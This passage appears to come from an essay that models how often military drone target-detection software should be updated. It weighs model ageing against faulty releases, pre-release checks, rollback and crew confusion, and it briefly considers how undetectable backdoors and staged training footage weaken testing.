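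The remedies Hatherley discusses include reporting changes to users and making new versions compatible with old ones, so that they rarely fail where the old version succeeded. He thinks each remedy has significant limits. Compatibility can conflict with accuracy. If the old version gets 850 of 1,000 test pictures right and the new one gets 900, the new one may still fail on 60 that the old one got right. To avoid those 60 errors, engineers might have to accept errors on some of the 110 pictures that only the new version gets right.

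Running the old and new versions side by side also helps here, because it shows where they differ. Before the crew in the example installs the new version, someone could tell them to start checking alerts in fields. The crew can easily remember one short message like that a month, but probably not one every two days.

### A model of the trade-off

A simple calculation can show how often to update. Detection falls by *a* points a week, and a new version restores it every T weeks, so the average loss from ageing is aT/2. Each new version has a probability p of being faulty, and a faulty one does harm L, measured in point-weeks (points of detection lost multiplied by the number of weeks). The average cost is:

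C = aT/2 + pL/T

As the interval between updates gets longer, the first term grows and the second shrinks. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, at T = √(2pL/a).

Suppose a = 2, p = 0.01 and L = 400 (for example, 50 points lost for eight weeks). The best interval is then two weeks, and the average loss is 4 points, half from ageing and half from faulty versions. Updating every week or every four weeks would raise the average loss to 5 points, so an interval half or twice as long as the best one is not much worse.

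A check that catches three-quarters of faulty versions lowers p to 0.0025, which makes the best interval one week and reduces the loss to 2 points. But if the check takes a week, each version has already lost 2 points by the time soldiers install it. This brings the total loss back to 4 points, the same as without a check.

The answer changes if models age more slowly. The table gives the lowest average cost, in points, for two rates of ageing.

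| Check before release | Detection falls 2 points a week | Detection falls 0.2 points a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| One day, catches half of faulty versions | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| One week, catches three-quarters | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Two weeks, catches three-quarters | 6.0 | 1.0 |

A one-day check is worth doing for both models, but a two-week check is worth doing only for the slow-ageing one. People who favour fast updates and people who favour long checks could therefore both be right about the models they have in mind.

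Rollback also helps, by reducing L. If crews notice a fault and restore the old version after one week instead of eight, L falls from 400 to 50. With no check, the lowest achievable loss then falls from 4 to 1.4 points, which is lower than with the one-day check alone. An army with fast-ageing models might gain more from quick rollback than from longer testing, as long as its crews can tell when something is wrong.

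The same formula can include the loss from confusing the crew. This loss occurs with every update, so it is not multiplied by p. If each update loses 2 point-weeks while crews adjust, the second term becomes (pL + 2)/T. The best interval without a check then grows from two weeks to about two and a half, and the average loss rises from 4 points to 4.9.

### Where the calculation fails

The model assumes that detection falls steadily, that each update fully restores it, that every update has the same chance of a fault, and that faults in one version are independent of faults in the next. It also counts only points of detection, so errors such as strikes on ambulances need a separate limit.

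Detection may fall in sudden drops rather than steadily. A drop of 25 points every 12.5 weeks also averages 2 points a week, but updating every two weeks would then be mostly wasted, because most updates would arrive when nothing had changed. Suppose engineers need a week to build a version. On the fixed schedule, the average loss is 6 points, including 2 from the build time. If they update only after a drop, they lose 25 points for one week in every 12.5, or 2 points on average, and faulty versions add only 0.3, for a total of 2.3 points.

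This saving depends on noticing the jump at once, which is hard because missed vehicles are difficult to count. Delays for testing also do the most harm just after a jump. An extra week of testing would add another 2 points to the average loss, all of it in a week when the model was already failing. Engineers could instead run their one-day tests and start a trial on a few drones the next morning.

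When an attacker is persistent, we can't assume that a check catches the same share of all faults. If half the faulty versions contain backdoors that testers cannot find, the one-week check lowers p only from 1% to 0.625%. The loss then rises to 5.2 points, so by this measure the check does more harm than good.

Updating less often also does less to stop an attacker than to prevent accidental faults. Halving the number of updates halves the chances for an accidental fault, but staged footage keeps arriving between updates, so each version contains twice as much of it. If the army trains on everything it collects, updating less often delays the staged footage but does little to keep it out. Slower updates would help against staged footage only if engineers used the extra time to find out where the footage came from and whether the vehicles in it were real.
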